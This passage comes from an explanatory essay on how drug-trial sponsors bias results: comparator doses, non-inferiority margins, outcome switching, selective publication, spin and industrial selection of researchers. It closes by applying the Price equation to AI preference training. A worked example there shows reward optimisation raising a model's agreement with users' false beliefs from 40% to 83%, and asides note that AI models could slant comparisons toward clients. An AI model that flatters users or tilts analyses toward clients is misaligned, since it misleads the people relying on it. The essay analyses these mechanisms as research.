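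A company can also choose patients in whom a competitor's treatment is likely to fail. Oostrom recounts a dispute over St John's wort, a herbal remedy that a 1996 review had found more effective than placebo in mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then backed a trial in major depression, and the herb did no better than placebo. Critics objected that the patients were seriously depressed and that even the herb's strongest advocates did not recommend it for them. The trial's investigators complained that earlier research had tested the herb against inadequate doses of antidepressants. The review and the trial could both be right about the patients they covered.

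The choice of patients can also determine which dose is defensible. Doctors prescribe 50–300 mg of amisulpride a day for the "negative" symptoms of schizophrenia, such as social withdrawal, and 400–800 mg for "positive" ones, such as hallucinations and delusions. Ziprasidone's maker compared the two drugs in patients with mainly negative symptoms, using 100–200 mg of amisulpride. That dose is reasonable if the patients had few positive symptoms, but the entry rule required only a six-point gap between the two symptom scores, so they could have had plenty of both. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* (2009), by a team that overlaps with Heres and colleagues, reports that even at this dose, fewer patients on amisulpride than on ziprasidone dropped out because their treatment wasn't working.

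### When to measure, and what

The FDA gives the example of two painkillers tested in dental patients, one that works quickly and one that lasts longer. Which drug does better may depend on when the researchers ask about pain, though both speed and duration matter to patients. A short trial similarly favors a drug that acts fast, and it may end before slow harms such as weight gain have fully appeared. The sponsor can defend a short trial by pointing out that long trials cost more and lose more patients.

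A surrogate outcome is a quick measurement that stands in for the result patients care about, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. Surrogates have a legitimate use in early exploratory trials, when the company is still finding out whether the drug has any effect and at what dose. A guideline from the European drug regulator, EMEA (2006), describes these trials as fairly short, with narrow groups of patients and surrogate outcomes. A trial that waited for enough strokes might need thousands of patients and several years.

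A drug can improve a surrogate measure without improving the outcome it stands in for, or can cause harm that the measure misses. Some drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, for example, turned out to increase deaths. A sponsor who measures only the surrogate can report an improvement without finding out whether the drug helps or harms patients.

Even when a trial measures outcomes that plainly matter, the sponsor can choose the ones that favor its drug. Clot-dissolving drugs save lives after a heart attack but can cause bleeding in the brain. A stronger new drug may therefore beat an older one if the trial counts only deaths, but lose to it if the trial counts deaths and disabling strokes together. Heres and colleagues describe a case in which the result is almost certain in advance. A company whose drug is known to cause little weight gain sponsors a trial comparing weight gain on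 that drug and on one known to cause a lot. One can reasonably ask why any patient should take part.

### How much worse is "equivalent"?

Many trials are designed to show only that a new drug is not worse than an established one by more than a set amount, called the margin. In these non-inferiority trials, the new drug passes if the confidence interval for the difference rules out anything as bad as the margin. Such trials can spare very ill patients a placebo, and with a generous margin they need fewer patients than a trial designed to show that the new drug is better.

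The result then depends on the margin. Addington and colleagues measured improvement on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS) and divided the average improvement on ziprasidone by the average improvement on risperidone. According to Heres and colleagues, ziprasidone would count as equivalent if the lower end of the confidence interval for this ratio was just over 60%.

This ratio can make a drug seem to keep more of its rival's effect than it does, because it also counts the improvement patients would have had on placebo. The 2009 meta-analysis mentions an average gap of only 10 PANSS points between the newer antipsychotics and placebo. Suppose that patients on the established drug improve by 20 points (an invented figure), of which 10 would have happened on placebo.

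| | Improvement | Advantage over placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Established drug | 20 points | 10 points |
| New drug, if its best estimate is 80% | 16 points | 6 points |
| New drug, at the 60% margin | 12 points | 2 points |
| Placebo | 10 points | 0 points |

A drug at the margin produces 60% of the established drug's improvement, but only a fifth of that drug's advantage over placebo. The new drug in the second row would pass with a confidence interval of, say, 62% to 102%, even though the trial would not have ruled out a loss of about three-quarters of that advantage.

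Even a placebo could count as equivalent to the established drug in a large enough trial. If patients on the established drug improved by 30 points and its advantage over placebo was still 10, patients on placebo would improve by 20 points, or 67% as much, which is above the 60% threshold. The tipping point is an improvement of 25 points on the established drug, because patients on placebo would then improve by 15, exactly 60% as much.

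The FDA guideline says the margin cannot be larger than the smallest advantage over placebo that the established drug reliably shows, and that companies should calculate it from that advantage, not from "uncontrolled measures such as change from baseline". But it also says the choice is partly a matter of clinical judgement and acknowledges that there was little published experience of how to calculate a margin, so a company that chose 60% in those years was not breaking a clear rule.

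Passing such a test would be poor evidence that ziprasidone works as well as risperidone, though this doesn't mean that ziprasidone is ineffective. In the head-to-head trials pooled by the 2009 meta-analysis, risperidone was better by 4.6 points. That is nearly half of the average advantage over placebo, so a drug with that deficit could easily pass a test with a 60% margin.

A generous margin makes it easier for the company to conclude that its drug is "about as good" as another without changing any measurements, so someone who checked all the patients' scores would find nothing wrong. An AI model that writes a comparison for a client also has to decide how close counts as "about as good", usually without a protocol that fixes the answer in advance. Drug trials cannot show whether models make that decision in the client's favour.

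### Keeping only the patients who responded

Some schizophrenia trials had a short phase for acute illness, followed by a continuation of up to a year for only those patients who had responded in the first phase. This design makes sense for studying relapse, because patients have to get better before they can relapse, but it is a poor way to compare how well two drugs work over a year.

Suppose 100 patients start on each drug, and 60 respond to the rival but only 40 to the sponsor's drug. If 90% of the responders in each group are still well a year later, the continuation phase shows a tie at 90%. But of all the patients who started, 54 are well on the rival and 36 on the sponsor's drug. The continuation phase leaves out the patients who didn't respond, and more of them were on the sponsor's drug. For this reason, Heres and colleagues advise interpreting the follow-up results in the ziprasidone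 trial carefully. The same trial ruled out the 4 mg dose of risperidone and used the 60% margin.

### Did these choices change the results?

Heres and colleagues describe most of the problems as subtle, see no attempt by sponsors to mislead readers, and say there is no proof that any of the choices affected a result. The only way to test that would be to repeat a trial without the suspect choice.

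Another reason for caution is that the two researchers who read the full reports knew who had paid for each trial and were looking for features that could favour the sponsor. If they had looked as hard for features that could hurt the sponsor, they might have found some of those too. The nine independent trials in the collection were also an imperfect comparison. They had between nine and 113 patients per group, often too few to detect a difference, and Heres and colleagues note that independent researchers can also choose questionable doses and patients.

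The 2009 meta-analysis is the best available check. It pooled 78 blinded trials with 13,558 patients and compared their PANSS symptom scores instead of the conclusions in their abstracts. The contradictions largely disappeared, and the three drugs formed a consistent ranking. Olanzapine beat risperidone by 1.9 points and quetiapine by 3.7, and risperidone beat quetiapine by 3.2. Leaving out company-sponsored trials did not change the results. Olanzapine even did better than aripiprazole in two trials paid for by aripiprazole's maker. *Second-generation versus first-generation antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia*, a meta-analysis of trials comparing newer drugs with older ones, also found no consistent effect of sponsorship or of the comparator's dose.

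This suggests that much of the circle came from what the abstracts emphasised. Trial design may also have contributed. When two companies each design trials that favour their own drug, pooling the results can cancel out the biases, and the meta-analysis acknowledges that its statistical test for an effect of sponsorship was weak.

The exception is clozapine, which did no better than risperidone across all the trials but beat it by 6.6 points in the two where clozapine's average dose exceeded 400 mg. Clozapine against risperidone was also the only comparison in which sponsorship made a significant difference (6.3 points). We would expect both findings if sponsors were influencing the result through the dose. Two trials cannot separate the effect of the dose from that of the sponsor, however, so this explanation is worth investigating but the evidence for it is weak.

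### Why Oostrom found so little

Oostrom's estimate that trial design explains about 4% of the funding effect covers only the design choices the method could detect, so it conflicts much less than it seems to with the idea that design matters.

| Design choice | How Oostrom's analysis treats it |
|---|---|
| Rival drug | Held fixed, so it cannot contribute |
| Outcome and when to measure it | Held largely fixed by using standard measures |
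| Starting dose, trial length, patients' age, sex and severity | Observed, with little apparent effect |
| Highest dose and speed of increase | Not observed |
| Earlier failure on the rival drug | Not observed |
| Non-inferiority margin | Irrelevant, because it changes the verdict and not the scores |

Holding the pair of drugs fixed means the estimate leaves out any advantage a company gains by choosing to compare its drug with one that is easy to beat. Capping olanzapine at 15 mg would not show up either if the starting dose was normal. Oostrom says that other features missing from the data, such as patients' willingness to take their pills, their other illnesses and how closely staff monitored them, might be notable parts of the effect.

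About three-quarters of Oostrom's data come from antidepressant trials, while all the examples that Heres and colleagues collected involve schizophrenia drugs. Oostrom suggests that psychiatry may give sponsors less scope than other fields to design trials that favor their drugs, because it is hard to predict which patients and conditions will suit a psychiatric drug.

So once a company has chosen the comparison treatment and the outcome, its remaining design choices probably shift the average symptom score in psychiatric trials only modestly, although the wide interval around the 4% means the effect could be larger. The choice of comparison treatment or margin can change a trial's conclusion without showing up in that estimate. A high dose of risperidone was likely to make the drug look worse, at least partly by causing stiffness and tremor, but neither Oostrom nor the 2009 meta-analysis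 compared the drugs on side effects.

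## How do the choice of outcomes and the reporting favour the sponsor?

When a trial ends, the sponsor often decides which measurements to analyse, which to present as the main result, whether to publish and how to word the abstract. It can make each choice in its product's favour.

In two trials of olanzapine against risperidone, for example, each abstract emphasised the greater efficacy of the sponsor's drug. Olanzapine's maker sponsored one trial, in which the drugs did not differ on 21 of 25 measures of efficacy. Risperidone's maker sponsored the other, in which they did not differ on 33 of 37, including the main measures that the researchers had chosen in advance. Someone who read only the abstracts would think the trials contradicted each other, when both had found the drugs much alike.

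### Ten chances instead of one

Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the treatments were really equally good. A drug with no effect therefore has a 5% chance of producing a significant difference on any one outcome. If a trial measures ten independent outcomes, the chance of at least one significant difference is

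1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

Some of these chance differences would favour the comparator. The probability that at least one favours the sponsor's drug is 1 − 0.975^10, or about 22%, and the sponsor can leave the other results out of the abstract.

Many trials measure far more than ten outcomes. *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2004) found a median of 27 in 102 trials from Denmark. These outcomes are rarely independent. A depressed patient who starts sleeping better will often have more energy too, so measuring both gives less than two separate chances of a lucky result. The table shows the chance of at least one significant difference, in either direction, for a drug with no effect. It assumes that every pair of outcomes is equally correlated and that the scores follow a bell curve.

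| Correlation between outcomes | 10 outcomes | 27 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 40% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 48% |
| 0.9 | 13% | 17% |
| 1 (identical) | 5% | 5% |

Correlation between outcomes lowers the risk of a false positive, but with ten outcomes correlated at 0.5, the risk is still nearly six times the intended 5%. Correlation also makes chance findings cluster. If patients on one drug happen to sleep better, their energy and mood scores will probably be better too, and a paper can then present three significant results as if they confirmed one another. The olanzapine trial found four differences in 25 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about one on average. Olanzapine may have had a small real advantage, or one chance fluctuation may have shown up in four related measures.

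The standard protection against false alarms is to name a primary outcome in the protocol, the plan that researchers write before the trial starts. They then judge the trial by one test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and treat all other outcomes as secondary. An AI model that analyses a spreadsheet for a client can try dozens of comparisons in a minute, and each one adds to the risk of a false alarm.

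### Whom to count

Even when the outcome is fixed, researchers must decide which patients to include in the analysis. An intention-to-treat analysis counts every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to, while a per-protocol analysis counts only those who followed the treatment as planned.

Suppose 100 patients start on a drug and 100 on placebo, and 40 in each group get better. Side effects lead 30 patients to stop taking the drug, while 10 stop taking the placebo, and none of those who stop get better. An intention-to-treat analysis counts everyone who started, so the success rate is 40% in both groups. A per-protocol analysis counts only those who kept to their treatment, so the rate is 57% for the drug and 44% for placebo. The drug looks better because the analysis leaves out 30 patients who didn't improve on it, but only 10 who didn't improve on placebo.

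*Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* cites a review of antidepressants in which the published papers mainly used per-protocol analyses, although the companies had to give regulators the intention-to-treat results. Reporting a per-protocol analysis is not necessarily wrong, because it is a useful check on the main analysis.

Readers can't rely on the label given to an analysis either. Vedula, Li and Dickersin (2013), in *Differences in Reporting of Analyses in Internal Company Documents*, compared papers on gabapentin, an epilepsy drug that Pfizer sold as Neurontin, with the company's own files, which had come out in a lawsuit. They found six definitions of "intention to treat", none of which matched the accepted one. In three of ten trials, the paper and the internal report also gave different numbers of randomised patients. One of the three papers was only a conference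 abstract with preliminary results, and another differed by a single patient. The third, on bipolar disorder, reported an intention-to-treat analysis of 25 patients, while the internal report recorded 42. Vedula and colleagues could not find the reason, and someone who read only the paper would not have known about the discrepancy.

### Switching the main outcome

Outcome switching means reporting a different main outcome from the one chosen before the trial. Detecting it requires the original plan, which journals seldom printed in the 1990s. Chan and colleagues used protocols kept by the ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg, which had approved the trials in 1994 and 1995. Industry paid the full cost of 56 of the 102 published trials and part of the cost of another 17.

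Of the 82 trials that named a primary outcome in the protocol or the paper, 51 (62%) had a major discrepancy between the two. The researchers demoted a planned primary outcome in 26 trials, omitted one in 20, promoted a lesser outcome to primary in 12, and introduced a primary outcome that the protocol had not mentioned in 11, with some trials counted more than once. None of the papers disclosed the change. When Chan and colleagues asked the researchers whether they had left any outcomes unreported, 42 of the 49 who answered said no, and all 42 answers were false.

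The evidence that the researchers made these changes to get favourable results is mixed. The changes favoured significant results in 16 trials and non-significant results in 14, and their direction was mixed or unclear in the other 21. Changes in some of the 14 may still have helped a sponsor, since a significant result can favour the rival drug, and a company may want no significant difference in side effects. Some protocols were also vague.

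The bias is clearer in how completely the papers reported each outcome. Statistically significant efficacy outcomes had 2.4 times the odds of being reported in enough detail for a meta-analysis. For example, papers that fully reported 71% of the significant outcomes and 50% of the others would produce this ratio.

Chan and colleagues found no significant link between the size of this bias and who had paid for the trial. Industry was the sole funder of 61% of the trials with switched outcomes and 49% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Publicly funded trials had the same problem. Among 48 Canadian trials that had won government money in a peer-reviewed competition, 40% changed a primary outcome, and the odds of full reporting were 2.7 times as high for significant efficacy results as for nonsignificant ones. Industry had shared the cost of 20 of these trials, but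 the other 28 had no company money. Outcome switching therefore seems to be a general problem in medical research, including industry-funded trials.

### Trials that never reach the journals

To sell a drug in the United States, companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use in the application, including its planned outcomes and analysis, and then submit the results. The FDA's files therefore record what companies planned and found, regardless of what they later published.

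For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched for the matching journal articles.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
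| Positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The FDA judged only 38 of 74 trials (51%) positive, but 48 of the 51 trials published in journals (94%) appeared positive. Papers presented 11 trials as positive that the FDA had not judged so. In all 11, the planned primary outcome had not reached significance. Nine of the papers left that outcome out, and two gave it less prominence than a more favourable result.

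Turner and colleagues also measured the drugs' advantage over placebo in standard deviations. It was 0.31 across all the trials in the FDA's files. For the published trials alone, it was 0.37 using the FDA's figures and 0.41 using the journals' figures. So roughly 0.06 of the 0.10 inflation came from missing trials and 0.04 from how the papers reported the rest. Each drug still beat placebo when all its trials were counted, but a doctor who relied on the journals would have thought the drugs about a third more effective than they were.

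Turner and colleagues counted trials as unpublished if they appeared only in articles covering several trials at once. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* re-examined the same 74 trials and found that 23 had appeared only in such articles and just nine were completely unpublished. Readers could find the individual result on the original question, whether the drug beat placebo, for only 22% of the trials published solely in combined articles.

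These studies don't show how much of the selection the companies caused. Journals may have rejected the dull papers, and every trial in the FDA's files came from a company, so there was no independent comparison group. Oostrom's psychiatric data are more informative, since a good result raised the chance of publication much more for sponsored arms than for unsponsored ones. In Canada, 57 of 105 government-funded trials were also unpublished, but of the 50 investigators who gave a reason, 40 were still running the trial or writing it up, and only one blamed a lack of significant results. Researchers may not be candid about this, but selective publication seems more closely tied to sponsorship than outcome switching is.

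The problem is smaller for newer drugs. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the analysis with 30 trials of four antidepressants approved from 2008 to 2013. Companies openly published 47% of the trials that were not positive, compared with 11% for the older drugs, and the inflation of apparent efficacy fell from 0.10 to 0.05.

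Two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine show how hard the remaining cases are to judge. Both were negative, and they were published only in one combined article. The planned analysis filled in a dropout's missing scores by carrying the last one forward. The article instead used a statistical model that draws on all the recorded scores, and the combined result became significant. When Turner and colleagues combined the two trials' planned results, they found an advantage of 0.10 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.28. The model is a respectable method. The article did report that each trial had failed on its own, but only from the fifth page of the results section, while the abstract gave the significant result.

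### Spin

Spin is wording that makes a result look better than the data support. *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010), by Isabelle Boutron and colleagues, defines it as reporting strategies that present a treatment as beneficial although the primary outcome was not statistically significant, or that distract readers from that fact. The definition includes these strategies "whatever their motive".

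The team took all the randomised trials published in December 2006 and selected the 72 with a clear primary outcome that was not statistically significant. An honest abstract for any of these trials would have reported a disappointing result. NEJM Clinician reports spin in 18% of the titles, 38% of the abstracts' results sections and 58% of their conclusions. Spin was therefore most common in the part of the abstract that a hurried doctor is most likely to read. *“Spin” in wound care research* reports that 49 of the 72 abstracts had some spin.

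Much spin is mild. Singstock, Abdul Khader and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, examined 71 trials in myeloma, a blood cancer, and found spin in the reports of 25. Twenty of those reports used optimistic language, such as calling non-significant findings "encouraging" or describing a "trend toward improvement", and twelve stressed secondary outcomes.

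In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news stories*, Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) tested whether spin changes what readers believe by comparing how patients and carers interpreted news stories with and without spin about drug studies. According to Singstock and colleagues, earlier research has linked spin to overestimates of benefit and too little attention to toxicity, and has shown that it can influence how clinicians interpret a trial. There is less evidence that these impressions change what clinicians prescribe.

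Independent researchers spin their results too. Chiu, Grundy and Bero (2017), in *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, reviewed 35 reports on spin and pooled the comparisons between funders. There was no clear difference, with a risk ratio of 1.08 for industry-sponsored studies (interval 0.87 to 1.34), as reported in *Spin reporting is common in pilot and feasibility trials*. Results vary by field. In wound care, 89% of industry-funded abstracts had spin, compared with 60% of those with non-profit support, while *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology* found no link with funding.

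In myeloma the pattern was reversed, with spin in eight of 12 trials funded by non-profits and 14 of 54 with industry funding. This may be largely because 30 of the 37 trials funded by industry alone had met their primary outcome, compared with five of the 12 non-profit ones, and authors have less reason to spin a successful trial. After Singstock and colleagues adjusted for this and a few other features, funding was no longer significantly associated with spin.

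These figures don't fit well with Cochrane's finding that conclusions agree with results less often in sponsored papers. That finding rests on only six papers, so it may not hold up. But the comparisons of spin also miss failed trials that a company never publishes, because there is no abstract to check. Similar rates of spin also need not do similar harm, because an academic may exaggerate whatever seems publishable, whereas a company's papers presumably all favour the same product.

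### Inside a publication strategy

Published papers rarely explain why choices were made, but the lawsuits over gabapentin made the company's correspondence available. *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases* (Vedula, Goldman and colleagues, 2012) examines documents on 20 trials, 12 of them published. The trials tested gabapentin for migraine, bipolar disorder and two kinds of pain, uses the FDA had not approved.

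The company's marketing assessments compared two ways to increase sales for such a use. The company could seek approval, or it could run trials and spread the results through medical journals, which the documents call a publication strategy. The migraine assessment recommended the publication strategy, and recommended publishing the results "if positive".

One trial in diabetic nerve pain was not positive. The internal report was ready in February 2000, but a senior marketing manager wrote that the marketing side was "not interested at all in having this paper published because it is negative", and colleagues wanted two British studies to come out first. The company submitted a paper in 2002. One journal rejected it, and reviewers at a second criticised it. The results appeared in 2003 in a review article that pooled five company trials and claimed an overall benefit. A medical writing firm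 had drafted the article around a list of "key messages", and the published version did not mention the firm. Another trial with a non-significant result took nearly seven years to appear in full.

Vedula and colleagues found spin in eight of the 12 published trials. In one case, employees discussed how to make a comparison "sound better than it looks on the graphs". The subject line was "spinning Serpell", a reference to the trial's lead investigator. An earlier study of the files, summarised in NEJM Clinician, found that the primary outcomes in eight of 12 published reports differed from the planned ones. Of the 28 primary outcomes in the papers, 12 were new.

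This evidence calls for caution, partly because one of the researchers had been an expert witness against Pfizer and several others were lawyers in the case. In ABC News' *Trial Data on Anti-Seizure Drug Might Have Been Manipulated*, Pfizer responded to the earlier study by calling the suggestion that it had tried to mislead doctors "untrue" and objecting that the research came from a report written for litigation. Vedula and colleagues acknowledge that they looked at one drug and had no non-profit trials for comparison, and they cannot say how much the papers contributed to the rise in gabapentin prescriptions. Still, the emails are direct evidence of motive, which the statistical studies lack.

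### Where does this become misconduct?

Almost every practice in this section can be done innocently. It seems to stop being innocent when someone knowingly hides a choice that readers need to know about to interpret the result, or makes a claim they know the data contradict. The table applies that test, which is ethical, not legal.

| Practice | Defensible | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Trying many outcomes or analyses | The paper says how many and labels them exploratory | The authors pass off a lucky find as the planned test |
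| Changing the primary outcome | New evidence or a practical obstacle forces the change, and the paper explains it | The authors change it after seeing the results and conceal this |
| Not publishing a trial | Journals reject it, and the company makes the results available elsewhere | The company hides it while telling doctors that the evidence is favourable |
| Optimistic wording | The null result is just as prominent | The authors claim a benefit that they know the trial did not find |

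Most of the cases in the studies above fall between the last two columns. None of the Danish papers mentioned their changes, but some of the researchers may not have realised that "primary" should refer only to an outcome chosen in advance. The desvenlafaxine article disclosed the awkward results, but where few readers would look.

The gabapentin emails come much closer to showing wrongdoing. Holding back a paper because it is negative, while promoting the drug with favourable ones, is wrong, though it was not necessarily illegal. Vedula and colleagues point out that no regulation required companies to publish all their findings. Pfizer's subsidiary Warner-Lambert paid $430 million in 2004 to settle charges over promoting the drug for unapproved uses, as NEJM Clinician reports, not over how it had reported the trials.

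Without the emails, an outsider could have compared the papers with the protocols and shown that the outcomes had changed, but not whether anyone had meant to mislead.

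## How can selection produce bias that nobody intends?

A company can bias the research on its product without asking anyone to slant a study. If researchers already disagree about how to test a drug, the company can fund those whose methods make the drug look good. The money lets them do more of the same work, and a court would find no emails like the ones about gabapentin. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, call this industrial selection. Preference training also works by selection, but of answers instead of researchers, and much of the mathematics is the same.

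### The antiarrhythmic drugs

Many people who survive a heart attack have frequent extra heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death. In 1979 the Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown proposed that suppressing irregular heartbeats might save lives, but he warned that the drugs could make the irregularity worse, and he thought the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. The researchers around him gave the drugs only to high-risk patients and judged the treatment by how many patients died.

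Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were much more enthusiastic. They judged a drug by whether it suppressed the extra beats, a surrogate outcome that can be measured in days or weeks. Measuring survival takes years and costs far more. Drug companies looking for academic partners naturally went to researchers like these two. When the manufacturers held a conference on how the FDA should evaluate such drugs, they arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker argued that counting cardiac deaths would be "unreasonably expensive", and another that Lown's way of grading patients was unsuitable for research. Researchers with other views attended, but the organisers did not give them speaking slots.

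The companies funded other researchers rather than fight the sceptics. Winkle had company money at first, but the companies cancelled his contracts after he noticed that the drugs might have deadly side effects and began testing them more rigorously. Researchers who kept to the view that suited the companies published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on FDA advisory panels. Suppressing extra beats gradually became the standard measure of success, even among researchers with no industry funding. Holman and Bruner point out that Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after he began working with industry, so he could honestly say that the money had not changed his mind.

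The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which had US government funding, finally counted the deaths. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients first took the drugs, which suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. Only those 1,727 went on to the main trial, which randomly assigned them to stay on a drug or get placebo. By the surrogate measure, the treatment had already worked in every one of them. After ten months on average, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. The final count, in Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991), was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Doctors had been prescribing such drugs widely, and Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs caused tens of thousands of deaths,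 if not hundreds of thousands.

*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that philosophers of medicine usually take the case to show that a plausible theory of how a drug works is no substitute for a trial. Holman and Bruner ask why so many cardiologists accepted the theory. Their answer is persuasive, but it is hard to say how much of the error the companies caused. A measure that gives an answer within weeks would appeal to any researcher, and the manufacturers not only chose whom to fund but also influenced who chaired the conference. Much of the story also comes from a single book. Many researchers with industry funding took leading roles in CAST, which counts in favour of the researchers' honesty.

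### A community of honest researchers

The money may have affected these researchers without their noticing. To show that selection alone can produce bias, Holman and Bruner built a simulation in which funding cannot change what anyone believes about their own methods.

The simulated community has 20 researchers and two options. Giving no treatment succeeds 50% of the time, and giving the drug succeeds 45% of the time, so the drug is worse than nothing. But each researcher has a method of judging success, and the method shifts the rates that he or she observes. Someone who counts suppressed heartbeats will see more successes with the drug than someone who counts survivors. The simulation draws each researcher's two rates from bell curves centred on 50% and 45%. It then runs through many rounds:

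1. Each researcher treats between 50 and 100 patients with whichever option he or she currently thinks is better.
2. Researchers update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with.
3. With a probability of 2% per round, one researcher leaves and a newcomer arrives. The newcomer copies the method of an existing researcher, and is more likely to copy one who treats many patients.
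4. The company pays for extra patients for every researcher whose method shows the drug succeeding more than 48% of the time, which is three points above the truth.

A made-up case shows what the company gains. Suppose the observed rates have a standard deviation of three points. About 16% of researchers, or three of the 20, will then qualify for company money. About 44% of these have methods that make the drug look better than no treatment, compared with about 6% of the rest. Suppose also that each researcher treats 75 patients per round, and that the company pays for another 100 for each researcher it funds. When an unfunded researcher leaves, the newcomer then has a 30% chance of learning from a company-funded researcher, up from 16% without the extra patients. The three also supply a larger share of the data that everyone else learns from.

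In the simulations, more varied methods made the community less likely to settle on the better option, even with no company involved. In many runs everyone ended up using the drug. Company funding made the better option even less likely to win out, and the effect grew with the amount of money. But when all the researchers used the same method, the company had no basis for choosing among them, so its money had no effect through selection. The pattern was similar whether researchers were in touch with many colleagues or only a few.

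The simulation shows that a research community can go wrong even if none of its members is dishonest or unconsciously biased, but it doesn't show how often that happens. The simulated researchers never criticise one another's methods, and nobody runs a trial like CAST. The simulated company also knows exactly how far each method favours the drug, while a real company would have to guess from past results. Drug companies now spend most of their trial budgets on contract research organisations, so choosing among independent academics may matter less than it did in the 1980s, although companies can choose among contractors too.

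### When rewarding merit makes it worse

Adding a funder with nothing to sell, the obvious remedy, can still direct extra money to the company's favourites. Holman and Bruner simulated an agency that supports productive researchers, defined as those who treat more than 75 patients per round. Researchers' own patient numbers are spread evenly between 50 and 100, so half would qualify without company money. The company pays for 20 extra patients, so anyone it funds needs only 55 of their own, and 90% of researchers have that many. The agency applies the same rule to everyone, but still gives a disproportionate share of its money to researchers the company funds.

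This made the community less accurate. Accuracy improved significantly when the agency ignored the patients the company had paid for and judged researchers only on the rest. Something like the less accurate case may have happened with the heart drugs, since many of the industry-funded researchers also had grants from the US National Institutes of Health.

The better rule would be hard to apply. An agency would have to know who paid for what, and that information is missing from many trial reports. It would also have to ignore good work when assessing applicants, which Holman and Bruner expect to be unpopular. Still, the simulation is a useful warning against treating a long publication list as independent evidence of merit when a company has paid for part of it.

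An AI developer could make a similar mistake by choosing example answers for a new model from those an earlier reward model had scored highly, then training the new model on the same kind of approval. Any bias in the scores would then count twice. This is an inference from the simulation, which was not about AI.

### Selection among answers

In the ideal case, preference training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results, where r is the reward model's score and β is the inverse of the drift penalty τ. A higher β means stronger optimisation.

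Shapira and colleagues use this to work out how training changes any feature of the answers. Suppose a user has stated a false belief. Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects the mistake, so the average of g is the rate of agreement. After training,

new average of g = average of (g × e^(βr)) / average of e^(βr)

where both averages on the right are over the original model's answers. Subtracting the old average of g gives

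change in g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / average of e^(βr)

Cov is the covariance, the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. It is positive when the two tend to be high together. So agreement increases exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average weight e^(βr) than correcting ones. This can happen without anyone wanting flattery, for example if agreeing answers score well only because they sound friendlier.

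For example, suppose the original model agrees with a false claim 40% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 while every correction scores 0. At β = 1 the calculation goes like this:

- An agreeing answer has a weight of e^0.5, or 1.65, and a correction has a weight of 1.
- The average weight is 0.4 × 1.65 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.26.
- For a yes-or-no feature, the covariance is the share of answers with it, times the share without it, times the difference in weight. This gives 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.156.
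- The change is 0.156 / 1.26 = 0.12, so agreement rises from 40% to 52%.

At β = 4 the agreeing answers have a weight of 7.39, and the same steps give 83%. With strong optimisation, a fairly mild preference among the judges produces a model that usually tells users what they already believe.

### Price's equation

Biologists have a well-known equation of this form. George Price published it in 1970, and *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) notes that Alan Robertson had independently found the covariance part in 1966 while working on dairy farming. In the notation of Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, it reads

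change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is a trait, such as height, and w is relative fitness, meaning how fast a type multiplies compared with the average. The covariance is the effect of selection. For example, if taller animals have more offspring, average height goes up. E means an average, and Δz is any change in the trait between parent and offspring, so the second term covers everything apart from selection.

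The formula for training follows when w is an answer's weight divided by the average weight and z is g. The second term is zero because the answers stay the same and only their frequencies change. *The Price equation program* (2018) derives the same special case for animals of two types whose offspring are always the same type as their parents.

Holman and Bruner's newcomers fit the equation as well. Because they copy methods in proportion to productivity, a newcomer's expected method differs from the community's average by

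Cov(productivity, method) / average productivity

In the made-up case above, this is the rise from 16% to 30% in the chance of learning from a company-funded researcher. Holman and Bruner compare their rule for replacing researchers to a standard model of evolution in small populations.

The equation suggests that a model is better compared to a whole research community, with each answer it might give as one researcher, than to a single scientist who wants to please a sponsor. Just as the antiarrhythmic researchers did not need to want anything from the companies for selection to bias their field, a model's answers can lean towards the user without any plan to flatter.

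However, a drug company and a reward model would both fit this equation even if they had nothing else in common. Frank stresses that it only describes change, and it holds for any population whatever the causes. It is still useful for finding the features that correlate with reward, including those nobody meant to reward, and for examining the second term, where the two cases differ.

### Choosing the best of several answers

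Shapira and colleagues show that best-of-N, the shortcut of returning the highest-scoring of N answers, also selects by covariance. Let U be the share of the model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Then

change in g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

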